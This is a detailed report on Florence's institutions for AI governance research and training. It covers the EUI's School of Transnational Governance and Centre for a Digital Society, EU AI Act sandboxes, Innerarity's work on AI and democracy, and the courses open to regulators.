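# Florence as a centre for European AI governance research and training

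## The institutions in Florence and how to judge whether they form a hub

Several public institutions in Florence work on artificial intelligence (AI) governance, meaning the laws, standards and internal rules that determine how people may build and use AI. The best known is the European University Institute (EUI), an intergovernmental graduate university and research institute. Two of its units, the School of Transnational Governance (STG) and the Centre for a Digital Society (CDS), study AI policy and train officials in it. The University of Florence, the Region of Tuscany and the city government work on related questions, sometimes with the EUI. Much of this work concerns the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems.

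### The European University Institute

European Community member states founded the European University Institute (EUI) by treaty in 1972, and its first 70 researchers arrived in 1976. It is an international organisation, so neither the Italian state nor the European Commission runs it. The states that have joined the treaty send representatives to a High Council, which approves the budget and appoints the senior leaders. Twenty-three states had joined by May 2025, according to the EUI's job notice *Chair (or Assistant Professors) in Digital Governance and Policy Innovation* (2025). Croatia's accession brought the number to 24, leaving Czechia, Hungary and Lithuania as the only EU members that have not joined.

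The European University Institute had revenue of €105.3 million in 2025, according to its *Activity Report 2025*. A little under a third, €32.4 million, was for external research projects. EU programmes supplied about €20.1 million of the project money, private funders €9.8 million and other public bodies €2.5 million. The Institute's other income includes contributions from the contracting states and a subsidy from the Commission. The revenue supports work in economics, history, law and political science, as well as the research centres and the STG, and the budget summary has no separate line for AI.

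One of the four research themes in the European University Institute's strategy for 2026 to 2031 is knowledge, power and trust in digital society. The strategy also includes a Tech Lab, where social scientists would work with engineers and policymakers, at first on digital infrastructure for a European public sphere. In April 2026 the Institute described the lab in the future tense and gave no staff numbers or budget.

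The EUI hires full-time professors on five-year contracts, which it can renew for three years. New professors therefore arrive regularly, but a specialism in AI policy lasts only as long as the EUI keeps recruiting for it.

### The School of Transnational Governance

The EUI set up the STG in 2017 to teach governance beyond the state, meaning how policy is made on cross-border problems that no single government can settle. The school, which now calls itself the Florence School of Transnational Governance, offers master's degrees and fellowships for policy professionals. It also sells executive education (short courses that do not lead to a degree) and holds policy dialogues, where researchers, officials, companies and civil society discuss one policy question.

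Miguel Poiares Maduro, a former Advocate General of the European Court of Justice, directed the Florence School of Transnational Governance when it was new, according to an interview with him in the Brunswick Review. Alexander Stubb, a former prime minister of Finland, took over in spring 2020, according to CIVICA's interview *Deciphering policy-making beyond the state* (2021). He left in 2024, the year he became Finland's president, and by that April the school listed Georgios Papakonstantinou as acting director. The current director is Johanna Mair, whose appointment the search firm Perrett Laver announced on 15 September 2025 in *Professor Johanna Mair appointed as Director*. The Hertie School in Berlin, where she is a professor, lists her as on leave to do the job. She researches how organisations address social problems; AI regulation is not her field.

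In the academic year 2024-25, the Florence School of Transnational Governance had 11 full-time and 24 adjunct professors, and it took in 55 new master's students and 20 Policy Leader Fellows (mid-career practitioners who spend time at the school), according to its *Relive the 2024-2025 academic year in 10 steps*. These numbers cover all subjects, and climate, migration, security and public administration draw on the same staff, so the 35 professors can't all be counted as working on AI. In the master's degree, digital policy is one of four sub-tracks within one of four specialisations. The school also hosts two large programmes against disinformation, which overlap only partly with AI policy. The one unit that clearly works on AI is the AI and Democracy Chair, a research programme under the philosopher Daniel Innerarity.

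The school tried to add to this in May 2025 by advertising for a chair in digital governance and policy innovation, or alternatively two assistant professors. The areas of expertise it listed included the regulation and implementation of AI. It planned interviews for September 2025 and a start in January 2026. No announcement of an appointee has come to light as of December 2026, but universities often fill chairs without much publicity, so the post may or may not have been filled. Thomas Streinz could be mistaken for the appointee because he researches digital governance and holds a joint chair at the EUI, according to IBC's *Professor Thomas Streinz*, a conference speaker's page. His biography there does not mention the STG post.

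### The Centre for a Digital Society

The Centre for a Digital Society (CDS) belongs to a different part of the EUI, the Robert Schuman Centre for Advanced Studies, an interdisciplinary research centre dating from 1993 with eight research programmes and about 350 scholars and staff. The CDS grew out of two older EUI programmes, on communications and media regulation and on competition policy, and its work still reflects them. Its core areas are innovation, competition, regulation and democracy, and it treats AI as one technology among several, alongside mobile networks and efficient computing. Its director, Pier Luigi Parcu, also runs the EUI's Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom.

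The Centre for Digital Society (CDS) receives money from the European Commission, through structural funding and competitive tenders, and from what are described on its *Donors* page as market donors. It accepts private contributions under EUI rules on research ethics and external funds, and the EUI was still finalising a new ethical funding framework in 2026. Private money does not discredit the research, but because the centre studies the regulation of markets, a reader relying on one of its policy papers has good reason to check who the donors are.

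The STG and the CDS are easy to confuse because both are at the EUI, train professionals, and write about digital technology and democracy. The names add to the confusion, since one of the programmes that became the CDS was a branch of the Florence School of Regulation, which is separate from both. People apply to the STG for a master's degree or a policy fellowship, while the CDS is the more likely place to find research on competition or platform regulation. The STG's staff numbers exclude the CDS, so anyone who credits CDS papers to the STG's professors will misjudge how productive each one is.

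### The university, the Region and the city

The University of Florence is an Italian public university, separate from the EUI. Some of its academics also have roles at the EUI. The Centre for Digital Society (CDS) lists Lapo Filistrucchi as an adviser on its *The team* page, and Ettore Maria Lombardi, who teaches private law and digital society law at the university, is a visiting fellow at the CDS.

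The Region of Tuscany, the regional government, has its seat in Florence and can pass its own laws. It has legislated on AI twice, in Regional Law 57/2024, which has an article on sandboxes, and in Regional Law 15/2026 on the responsible use of AI. Neither can override the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state.

The city government is mainly a user of AI. Its AI Adoption Plan covers the use of AI in its own administration from 2026 to 2028, and the city exchanges experience with other large cities through the Eurocities network.

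### The AI Act and regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The obligations it places on companies and public bodies depend on the risk a system poses.

The Act prohibits a small number of practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, control the quality of data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A system can be high-risk because of its use (the Act lists recruitment, education and border control, among others) or because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. For some other systems, the main duty is transparency. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and synthetic images, audio and text must carry a machine-readable mark. Most remaining software,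 such as spam filters, poses minimal risk, and the Act imposes almost no duties on it. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which many different applications run.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal published it on 24 July and it took effect three days later. The legislators' stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were both behind schedule, which made compliance harder than expected. The main changes for someone planning work in Florence are these:

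- The rules for high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.
- High-risk systems already on the market before those dates, if public authorities are meant to use them, have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
- New prohibitions, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026.
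- Organisations that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The earlier text obliged them to ensure a sufficient level of it.

The last of these directly affects training. Employers can no longer cite a strict legal duty to bring every member of staff up to a given level, so the case for a course depends more on its usefulness.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised arrangement in which a developer tests an AI system with guidance from a public authority. They first agree a plan setting out the objectives, timetable, methods and safeguards. The developer then builds, trains or tests the system for a limited time, sometimes in real-world conditions, before putting it on the market. Afterwards, the developer can use the documentation from the sandbox as evidence that the system complies with the Act. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory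 Sandboxes Work?*, participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are safe from administrative fines but remain liable for any damage they cause to others.

Regulatory sandboxes are meant to help companies, especially small ones, which pay nothing to take part, and to teach regulators how the rules work on actual systems. It is uncertain how well they do this. Supporters cite a study of the United Kingdom's sandbox for financial technology, in which participants later raised much more capital than similar firms outside it. The study is evidence about investors' confidence, but it doesn't show whether the products were any safer. Supervision may also be uneven. Marcelin points out in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that national authorities will have different resources and that developers might deliberately choose the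 least demanding sandbox.

Every member state must have at least one national AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the July regulation amended Article 57 of the AI Act to extend it. States may meet this requirement jointly. The Act also permits additional regional or local sandboxes, so Tuscany could have one, though it would not by itself meet Italy's national obligation.

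Only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review, and no later count has come to light. That state is almost certainly Spain, whose sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, according to Marcelin. The Spanish authority drew on this experience to publish compliance guidelines that December. Countries starting late can learn from this one example and from EUSAiR, an EU-funded project that helps member states set up sandboxes and runs pilots.

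A more recent decision does not change these rules. On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general, as The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). These broader sandboxes may temporarily suspend particular legal requirements. The agreement follows a September proposal from the Commission, which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, interprets as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The agreement is a non-binding recommendation, and the August 2027 deadline for AI sandboxes still applies.

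### Five tests for a hub

Institutions readily call themselves hubs. The Centre for a Digital Society describes itself as an academic hub, and the STG uses the term for its climate programme. The word has no agreed meaning in AI governance, so this report uses its own five tests, which no official body has endorsed.

1. Florence has specialist staff and output. There are people in the city whose main subject is AI governance, and they produce research, guidance or tools that outsiders can inspect. Totals for a whole school do not count towards this, and neither does an advertisement for a post.

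2. The institutions work together. The best evidence would be a project with shared money, staff or responsibility, for example between the EUI and the Region. A professor with a second affiliation is weaker evidence, because the link may end when that person moves on.

3. The subject draws people from elsewhere. The STG received 990 applications for its 20 fellowships in 2024, from more than 110 countries, so the school clearly attracts people. But the fellows also work on climate, security and much else, and the test asks who comes to Florence for AI governance in particular.

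4. The work changes rules or practice. Some law, official guideline, sandbox or administrative procedure is different because of what people in Florence did. This is the hardest test to apply. When a regulator adopts an idea, several research centres have usually proposed something like it, and a large audience at a conference proves very little.

5. The funding lasts. Core money from governments is more dependable than a grant with an end date, and a project that has found a second funder is in a better position than one still on its first.

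How much each test matters depends on the reader. A researcher considering a move will care most about staff and funding, while an official with a draft rule to try out needs to know whether earlier work had any effect. Joint work is probably the most important test of whether Florence is a hub, because an excellent institute that has little to do with its neighbours does not make a city a hub.

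## Doing AI governance research in Florence and bringing it to policymakers

Two lines of AI governance research stand out in Florence. In the AI and Democracy Chair at the STG, Daniel Innerarity and a small team do mostly theoretical work on how democratic politics changes as algorithms shape more of its decisions. At the University of Florence, a group of lawyers works on regulatory sandboxes and gives advice that a ministry or regional government could act on directly.

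### The AI and Democracy Chair

The STG founded the Chair with Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence and the Institute of Democratic Governance, which Innerarity directs. His team thinks nobody really knows what automation will do to politics, and that enthusiasts and pessimists both wrongly assume technology can replace politics. The enthusiasts expect technology to make up for weak governments, while the pessimists expect it to take political decisions out of people's hands. According to the European University Institute, the team asks what place political decisions have in an algorithmic democracy.

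Innerarity gives his answer in a book, *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, and explained it in the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interview *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*. He begins with common sense, the ability to grasp a situation and cope with incomplete information. He says machines lack it and need everything spelled out. This is the weakest step in his argument, because current language models regularly fill the gaps in vague instructions. A defence of democracy that depended on their failing to do so would be hard to sustain, but most of the rest of his argument doesn't rely on this claim.

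Innerarity then distinguishes two ways of bringing algorithms into government. In the first, algorithmic governance, algorithms carry out political decisions that are too complex for people to manage. He thinks this is unstoppable and accepts it within limits. His main worry is opacity. A citizen can ask a bureaucrat for reasons, and may or may not get them, but nobody fully understands why some systems decide as they do. He wants to distinguish kinds of opacity and demand a suitable form of transparency for each. His example of the danger is a Dutch benefits system in which an algorithm treated migrants' language mistakes as fraud.

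He calls the other a democracy of recommendations and rejects it. In it, a government would infer what citizens "really" want from their digital traces, much as Amazon infers what they might buy, and would act on those inferences instead of on votes and debate. Innerarity argues that this misunderstands what a preference is, because what people want "depends on what they say they want, not on what we infer". His second argument for democracy, taken from Spinoza, is that a whole population is unlikely to keep making the same mistake, and that opposition and free criticism make it even less likely. He concludes that people should intervene explicitly, and sometimes politically, throughout the life of an AI system.

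His interviewer, the political scientist Ana Sofía Cardenal, challenged his first argument. She said that radio and television influenced opinions long before algorithms did, so the autonomous citizen may be just a useful fiction. If so, it is hard to see why a stated wish should count for more than an inferred one. Innerarity didn't really answer, replying that people swing between inflated hopes of technology and panic about it, and that his book is a sedative. When Cardenal asked whether deliberative democracy was also a fiction, he agreed, but said it was useful because it limits the mere adding up of interests.

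A better reply for him would be that stated preferences could deserve priority even if outside influences helped to form them. When others challenge a view that someone has stated, the person can defend it or take it back, which isn't possible with a preference that a system has inferred without their knowledge.

Cardenal also asked about citizens who judge a government only by its results, which may be the more serious problem in practice. Innerarity said he had met well-educated democrats who were starting to think the Chinese model "not so bad after all". He answered that academics need a more appealing theory of procedures and that political systems need to deliver more. The second point is a large concession, because an argument about procedures may not persuade voters who come to believe that an automated system would deliver more.

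Innerarity's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024) presented these ideas to a policy audience. The 23-page report for UNESCO's Montevideo office and the Latin American Council of Social Sciences ends with recommendations for the democratic governance of AI.

The Chair is small. Innerarity is a part-time professor at the EUI and also has a post at the University of the Basque Country. The EUI lists five other team members, including the sociologist of science Helga Nowotny and the research fellow Marta Cantero Gamito. Emilia Gómez Gutiérrez, one of the six advisory board members, works at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

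The team also runs an Ibero-American network, REDemocracIA, which brings together governments, regulators, judges, academics, companies and civil society from Europe and Latin America. It began in October 2022 with a series of online discussions on subjects such as bias and the use of AI in courts, according to the European University Institute's *REDemocracIA*. The second seminar, that December, was about AI regulatory sandboxes. The European University Institute's *Activities & Events* lists speakers including an official from the Spanish secretariat that helped pay for the network, and Armando Guio of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Guio later contributed to the University of Florence's work on sandboxes, which makes him one of the few visible connections between the two lines of research.

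Spain's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation and NextGenerationEU, the EU's temporary pandemic recovery fund, financed the Chair from 2021 to 2025. It is unclear what has continued since. The last publicly announced dialogue, the European University Institute's *Empowering People in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was scheduled for May 2025. The Chair's news page, the European University Institute's *Highlights* (2025), dates from that March, so the lack of later events there is weak evidence that the Chair's work has stopped. The undated Catalan interview calls Innerarity holder of the Chair, but he could keep the title without a budget. There is no public sign of a new funder, and anyone hoping to join the team could ask the STG who pays for it now.

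### Sandboxes and who should run them

*Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) argues that governments should share AI sandboxes rather than each open their own. If every EU country opens one to meet the August 2027 deadline, and associated countries do the same, Europe will have nearly 30. Erik Longo is a professor of constitutional law at the University of Florence, and Filippo Bagni and Fabio Seferi research sandboxes with him.

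They give several reasons for joint sandboxes. Authorities that are short of staff and expertise could pool what they have. Companies could apply through one entry point and would have fewer lenient schemes to shop around for. Governments could build a joint sandbox on EU infrastructure that already crosses borders, such as the AI Factories, which offer supercomputing, or the testing facilities for healthcare, manufacturing, farming and smart cities. Governments would also have to share out the places fairly, for example by fixing each country's quota before applications open or by admitting projects in proportion to the applications from each country.

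Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, shares much of this diagnosis in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025). She doubts that national authorities have the capacity to run the sandboxes. Staff will need technical knowledge as well as knowledge of product safety and fundamental rights law, and experience with financial technology sandboxes has shown that close supervision is labour-intensive. She also expects coordination to be difficult, because authorities may interpret the AI Act differently from one another, or differently from the technical standards that most companies will follow.

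Joint sandboxes would help more with capacity than with coordination, since two groups of countries could still disagree and neither would control the standards. Longo and colleagues admit that there are few joint sandboxes to copy, particularly for AI, and that a shared scheme must still give every participating country an equivalent level of coverage.

Their second proposal is to test AI and cybersecurity compliance together. Many high-risk AI systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. That law allows sandboxes but doesn't require them. Longo and colleagues would merge the cybersecurity sandbox into the compulsory AI one. The AI authority would deal with risk classification and transparency, the cybersecurity authority with vulnerabilities, and the data protection authority with personal data. The maker of an AI medical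 device, for example, could then get consistent advice in one place. This would require more coordination between agencies in every project, which is one of the things Ahern thinks authorities will struggle with.

The three are less enthusiastic about sandboxes than their proposals suggest. They find it troubling that legislators so readily subject human relations and economic interests to experiments, and that the idea of a sandbox treats society as a laboratory. They leave these doubts unresolved. Bagni was working for the European Commission when the paper appeared, and the three addressed their advice partly to the Commission, which was preparing detailed rules for sandboxes. The paper presents his views as personal, but his job is still relevant to tracing the group's influence.

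In May 2026 the university's CybeRights Center held a workshop on the subject at Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), a conference in Brussels. Longo, Bagni and Seferi organised it with their colleagues Andrea Simoncini and Emma Bagnulo. The Center's resulting policy note, *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), makes 44 recommendations. It summarises expert opinion from the discussion and written contributions, without attributing views to individuals, and does not test which recommendations work.

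Its main message is that regulators should learn something from a sandbox that they can pass on, as well as helping individual companies comply. Applicants should name the question about data or accountability that their project would test. The authority should agree the method and expected outputs before the experiment starts, record failures, and publish a substantive report at the end. Contributors also want outsiders to be able to seek redress if a system under test harms them.

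The recommendations on failure are hard to reconcile. Contributors value failed projects for showing which safeguards and assumptions break down in practice, but they also want authorities to agree in advance that nobody will use a failed case to argue for looser rules. That condition is reasonable because a company shouldn't be able to weaken a safeguard by finding it expensive. But a requirement can be badly designed, and failed attempts to meet it would be some of the best evidence of that. A regulator who followed the advice strictly could clarify such a rule but would struggle to argue for relaxing it.

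Five of the recommendations are about regional and local sandboxes. These matter most for Florence because Tuscany was the first Italian region to approve its own sandbox rule, according to Mondaq's *Regulatory sandboxes for AI and cybersecurity*. A regional sandbox should have a clear mandate, enough legal and technical staff, and a working link to the national authority. National governments should set minimum conditions for admission, supervision and exit. The contributors think regions are well placed to involve the people a system affects, provided someone funds their participation.

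This is in tension with the 2025 paper, which aimed to reduce the number of sandboxes and warned that a mix of national, regional and local ones would be hard to coordinate. The two positions are compatible only if the regional sandboxes actually connect to the national scheme. A region that wants its own sandbox would be wise to work out that connection first.

Participation in a sandbox is voluntary, and Ahern also questions whether companies will want to take part. The authority generally can't relax the law for participants. They receive a final report that may speed up their conformity assessment but doesn't create a presumption that their system complies. Companies that follow harmonised standards will get that presumption, once the standards exist. Sandbox participants might also have to reveal trade secrets, or weaknesses they would rather fix in private. Ahern expects that large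 firms with good lawyers may choose not to join.

Early evidence from Spain is more encouraging. Ahern reports that 44 projects applied for the 12 places in its first round. That is decent demand, but it comes from a single pilot and doesn't show whether participants thought the effort worthwhile. The Florentine proposals could raise or lower demand. Combined advice on several laws would make a sandbox more useful to a small company, while public reports, documented failures and consultation with affected groups would add work. The CybeRights note acknowledges this problem and calls for an independent economic study of what participants gain and lose, without which Ahern's doubt remains unresolved.

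### EUSAiR and its Tuscan pilots

EUSAiR is led from Bologna, and the CybeRights note names Antonino Rotolo of the University of Bologna as its coordinator. Florence has a smaller role. EUSAiR supported the CPDP workshop. According to Solutions Magazine's *FARI2025* (2025), the CybeRights Center was also to hold a session on sandboxes in Brussels in November 2025 with EUSAiR and the EU AI Office, the Commission department that oversees much of the AI Act.

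By autumn 2025 the partners had also identified Tuscan use cases for the pilots, and the Region, the University of Florence and some technology companies planned to present them. Neither the names of the systems nor any results seem to be public. A Spanish government presentation describes a two-year EU project to support sandboxes, almost certainly EUSAiR, due to start in January 2025. On that schedule it would end around the start of 2027, before most countries have to open a sandbox.

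### Four meetings with officials

The Chair regularly reaches officials through an invitation-only policy dialogue, first held in June 2022. Participants meet under the Chatham House rule, so nobody may publicly attribute a view to anyone present. The rule lets officials speak more freely but makes a meeting's influence very hard to trace.

The second dialogue took place on 22 and 23 May 2023. Academics, officials and members of civil society discussed whether AI challenges democracy and how it could strengthen democratic structures, according to the European University Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2023). Ioannis Galariotis summarised the results in a policy brief, *Is artificial intelligence threatening democracy?*. Most participants thought AI could become a useful tool for democracies. The brief warns against handing political decisions to AI systems, because even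 complete data would not capture how people experience politics. Innerarity holds a similar position. The brief has no visible connection to any law or administrative decision.

The third dialogue, on 30 and 31 May 2024, returned to much the same questions. The European University Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024) adds the question of whether AI should take over some political decisions altogether. Ted Lechterman, who holds a chair at IE University in Spain, presented research on the different things people mean when they call for AI to be more democratic, according to IE University's *Policy Dialogue on AI & Democracy* (2024). Unlike the announcements for 2023 and 2025, the one for 2024 did not promise a policy brief, and none seems to exist.

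The meeting planned for 6 November 2025 was much more practical. Pier Luigi Parcu, Marco Botta and Elda Brogi of the EUI organised it with Simoncini and Longo of the University of Florence. The University of Florence's *Intelligenza artificiale e trasformazione digitale in Toscana* (2025), a provisional programme, divides the afternoon into two parts. The first was to be a closed workshop where the Region, the Metropolitan City of Florence and the associations of Tuscan provinces and municipalities would compare their AI projects and hear about the EUSAiR pilots. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the EU AI Office, was to join them and then give a public lecture on the European outlook for AI and the role of local communities. A round table with companies and regional managers would follow.

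There is no published account of the day, so it is uncertain whether Sioli spoke or whether the meeting went ahead as planned. Still, the preparation alone is evidence that the EUI and the university can work together on AI, with Tuscan authorities as their audience. The cooperation also appears to have continued, since three Tuscany Region employees and Thomas Streinz of the EUI contributed to the CybeRights note ten months later. They may have been in contact anyway, and there is no evidence that the November meeting led to their involvement.

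The last of the four meetings was part of a longer collaboration between the STG and the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the Luxembourg institution that lends to euro-area countries in financial difficulty. According to the ESM's *EUI-ESM Conference on Crisis Communication 2025* (2025), they began working on crisis communication in 2024 because most of the existing literature was about private companies. They held a workshop in Florence that April and a training course for executives in Luxembourg in December, and then published a handbook for public institutions. In November 2025, academics, communication experts and senior officials met in Florence to discuss how institutions can respond to overlapping crises and public distrust (Bojovic, *EUI–ESM Conference on Crisis Communication*, 2025).

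A workshop on AI in crisis communication was due to follow on 5 and 6 November 2026. Neither institution seems to have published a programme, a list of participants or any results, and the timeline in the European Stability Mechanism's *Public Crisis Communication* ends with the 2025 conference. The handbook is the most usable product of any of these collaborations because a press office can apply it directly. But it came out of the earlier work on crisis communication, and the partners have not yet published anything comparable on AI.

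## Choosing a course in AI governance in Florence

For someone who regulates AI, the most useful course in Florence is probably "New Trends in Digital Regulation", which the CDS runs with the OECD secretariat. It is the only short course in the city known to include a practical exercise on sandboxes. Beginners have less choice, because the STG's introduction to AI policy doesn't seem to have run since early 2025. The EUI's degrees cover little AI.

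### A general introduction

The Florence School of Transnational Governance (STG) course "AI and Governance" was for officials, consultants and NGO staff who needed the basics. It ran on Zoom from 28 January to 25 February 2025, in nine two-hour sessions, according to the STG's *AI and Governance*. The sessions covered human rights, inequality, the role of private companies, uses of AI in different policy fields and the direction of the technology. Participants also worked in small groups. They debated binding law against voluntary rules, represented countries at mock meetings, and used online AI data to prepare a fact sheet on their own field.

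Georgios Papakonstantinou, a former Greek finance minister, directed the course. The other teachers were José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission; Claus Haugaard Sørensen, a former Commission director-general; Hussein Kassim of the University of East Anglia; and Gaia Taffoni, an STG research fellow. They know a great deal about how governments and the EU make decisions, but none of them appears to be a computer scientist, so the course was better for learning about policy than about how AI systems work.

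The fee is unclear because the STG's discounted prices don't match its full price of €2,500. Studyportals' *AI and Governance*, a course directory listing, also gives €2,500 but may have copied it from the STG. The 10% early-bird discount should reduce the fee to €2,250, but the listed price is €1,000. Alumni get 20% off and should pay €2,000, but their listed price is €800. The difference is smaller for civil servants, who should pay €2,125 and are listed at €2,000. The alumni price would be correct if the full fee were €1,000, so the STG may have mixed up two sets of prices.

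There is no sign of a later edition. The STG may have moved the course material into its Global Executive Master, which has an AI module with a very similar description. The EUI advertises at least one of that degree's other modules to outsiders, but not this one. If the short course returns, it will need new legal content, because the EU amended the AI Act more than a year after the 2025 edition.

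The STG also taught some AI in a summer school on "agile governance", meaning policymaking that adapts quickly to change. One of its four days in July 2024 covered AI, big data and technology for government, according to the STG's *ETGN Summer School on Agile Governance*. The rest mostly covered planning for the future, leadership in a crisis and involving citizens. The STG ran it again in July 2025, charging €2,000, but there is no sign of a 2026 edition.

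### The course for regulators

The second edition of "New Trends in Digital Regulation" took place on the EUI campus from 25 to 28 May 2026. The Centre for Digital Society's final programme lists about 18 hours of teaching, including a little over six hours of simulations. Three evening talks added another six hours.

The first day covered EU digital law and experiments in regulation. Andrea Simoncini of the University of Florence spoke on international regulation, and three EUI researchers went through the main EU laws. The afternoon was on regulatory sandboxes, and the evening talk was on Europe's shortage of AI skills.

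On 26 May the subject was AI in public administration. Gerald Hopster of the Dutch data protection authority explained how the Netherlands monitors government and company algorithms. An official from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, discussed cooperation between authorities. Participants then had two hours to design a procedure for an agency newly mandated to classify AI systems by risk and oversee them.

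The third day was mostly about data and the overlap between regulators. Alexandre de Streel of the University of Namur discussed how data protection authorities work with other agencies, and two OECD specialists covered cooperation and national digital strategies. The day's simulation was about making different countries' cybersecurity rules compatible. On the final morning, Albert Sanchez Graells lectured on how governments should buy AI systems, and a discussion of good practice followed.

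Erik Longo and Fabio Seferi, two of the University of Florence's sandbox researchers, taught the sandbox afternoon. They lectured for an hour and then ran a simulation for two and a quarter hours. The programme lists it as a country case study on "public authorities in the sandbox era", which suggests that participants worked through one country's situation from the authority's side.

The exercise's scenario and materials don't seem to be public. A group could rehearse perhaps one or two of an authority's tasks in an afternoon, such as selecting applicants or agreeing a testing plan. An official who needs practice in a particular task should ask the organisers beforehand whether the exercise covers it.

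The June 2025 edition was shorter and more conventional. It had about 13 and a half hours of teaching, including three hours of group exercises, according to the Centre for Digital Society's *New Trends in Digital Regulation*. Longo and Seferi, speakers from the University of Florence, had one hour for sandboxes, with no simulation. The university became a co-organiser in 2026, with Simoncini among those responsible for the content. The 2026 edition was better for regulators because it doubled the practical work and spent three times as long on sandboxes.

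The next edition will be in person in Florence from 12 to 14 April 2027. The fee information in the Centre for Digital Society's *New Trends in Digital Regulation* mentions weekly virtual classes and assignments, but that text almost certainly belongs to "Regulating Digital Platforms", a five-week online course about the largest technology platforms. The Centre's *CDS Executive Training Courses 2026* lists the two courses separately.

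Public authorities pay €1,000 if they register by 31 January 2027 and €1,200 after that. Others pay €1,200 or €1,500. The 2027 course is half a day shorter than the last one, so it will probably drop some content. The CDS still advertises simulations but has not said in its course description whether one will be on sandboxes.

The STG has a broader alternative for people who write rules of any kind. Its four-day "High Quality Regulation" course in March 2026 included sessions on AI, climate and energy, according to the course listing from ReSPA, a training school for civil servants in the Western Balkans.

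### Degrees and longer courses

The Global Executive Master is a part-time degree for professionals, who typically have at least seven years' experience. It takes two years and includes more than 25 days in residence. In autumn 2026 the Florence School of Transnational Governance had 76 participants enrolled across all subjects, including 27 new ones from 23 countries. The school has not published how many chose technology.

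Participants take five electives in their second year. To specialise in technology and governance, they must choose three from that track and do their final project in the same area. The EUI's *Programme structure* currently lists only three electives for the track, on digital platforms, digital finance and AI governance, so specialists have to take all of them. Andrew Wyckoff, who used to run the OECD's science and technology directorate, teaches the AI module, which compares national policies and international agreements. All three electives are online, and participants spend much of their time in Florence on other skills, such as negotiation and managing change.

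The final project may be the best reason for an AI specialist to choose this degree. Each participant works on a real policy problem for an organisation, which can be their own employer, with mentors from that organisation and the EUI. Someone at a regulator could use the project to design or evaluate a sandbox. Participants would get far more supervised practice than in a short course, but a degree starting in autumn 2027 is too late to prepare them for the deadline that August.

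The EUI's *Information for applicants* lists tuition at €30,000, up from €28,000 in its January 2026 brochure. Public officials get 10% off, and another 10% if they apply by 1 February 2027 and don't depend on EUI funding. Both discounts together bring the price to €24,000. The European Stability Mechanism sponsors one official from a euro-area finance ministry.

The STG's Master in Transnational Governance is the full-time option, and digital policy is a small part of it. It lasts two years, according to Goingto.University's *Transnational Governance, MA*, and costs €14,000 a year. According to the EUI's *Fees & Deadlines*, only people who apply by 1 March 2027 can get full scholarships, if funds are available. The degree suits someone who wants a general education in cross-border policy and is content to study AI as one subject among many.

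The University of Florence has a more specialised postgraduate course on AI in public administration for people who work in Italian public bodies. Longo directs it, according to the university's *L'intelligenza artificiale al servizio delle pubbliche amministrazioni* (2026). The previous edition ran from late November 2025 to February 2026 and covered what AI can do for administrations and how it changes their organisation and work. The course would be better suited to a ministry or hospital that plans to use AI than to an authority that supervises other people's systems. The course material is in Italian, and the teaching probably is too.

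Two of the university's other programmes have AI in their names but are not mainly about governance. One is an 11-month master's in management and AI, taught in Italian on alternate weekends from February 2027, with applications due by 11 January (University of Florence, 2026). The *Ordinamento didattico del Corso di Laurea Magistrale in Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026) describes the other, a two-year degree in computer engineering. Either would teach a lawyer or policy official more about the technology than the EUI's courses would, but they would have to study the law elsewhere.

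### An example: preparing to run a sandbox

Suppose an official at a national regulator has to help open an AI sandbox by 2 August 2027. The official knows administrative law but has never supervised a test of an AI system. The two obvious courses in Florence are the CDS course and the STG course. A good outside comparison is a two-day course from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), which trains civil servants in Maastricht. The CDS hours are from 2026, and the EIPA hours include question time.

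| | CDS: New Trends in Digital Regulation | STG: AI and Governance | EIPA: AI Risk Management in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant content | Sandboxes, risk classification, cooperation between regulators | General AI policy | AI Act duties, enforcement, auditing, technical standards |
| Hours | About 18 | 18 | About 10 |
| Practical work | Over 6 hours, including 2¼ on sandboxes | Group work and role play | One session of 45 minutes |
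| Format | In person in Florence | Online | In person or by live stream |
| Fee for an official | €1,000 or €1,200 in 2027 | €2,000 or €2,125 in 2025 | Reduced rate for civil servants from 21 countries |
| Assessment | None listed; certificate for attendance | None listed; certificate for attendance | None listed; certificate for attendance |

The STG course is not an option because it has no edition to join, and it was too general for this job. Of the other two, the CDS course is the better choice if the sandbox simulation returns in 2027, because it is the only course in which the official would practise something close to the actual work. It also leaves more than three months before the deadline, and the official would meet regulators from other countries who face the same problem.

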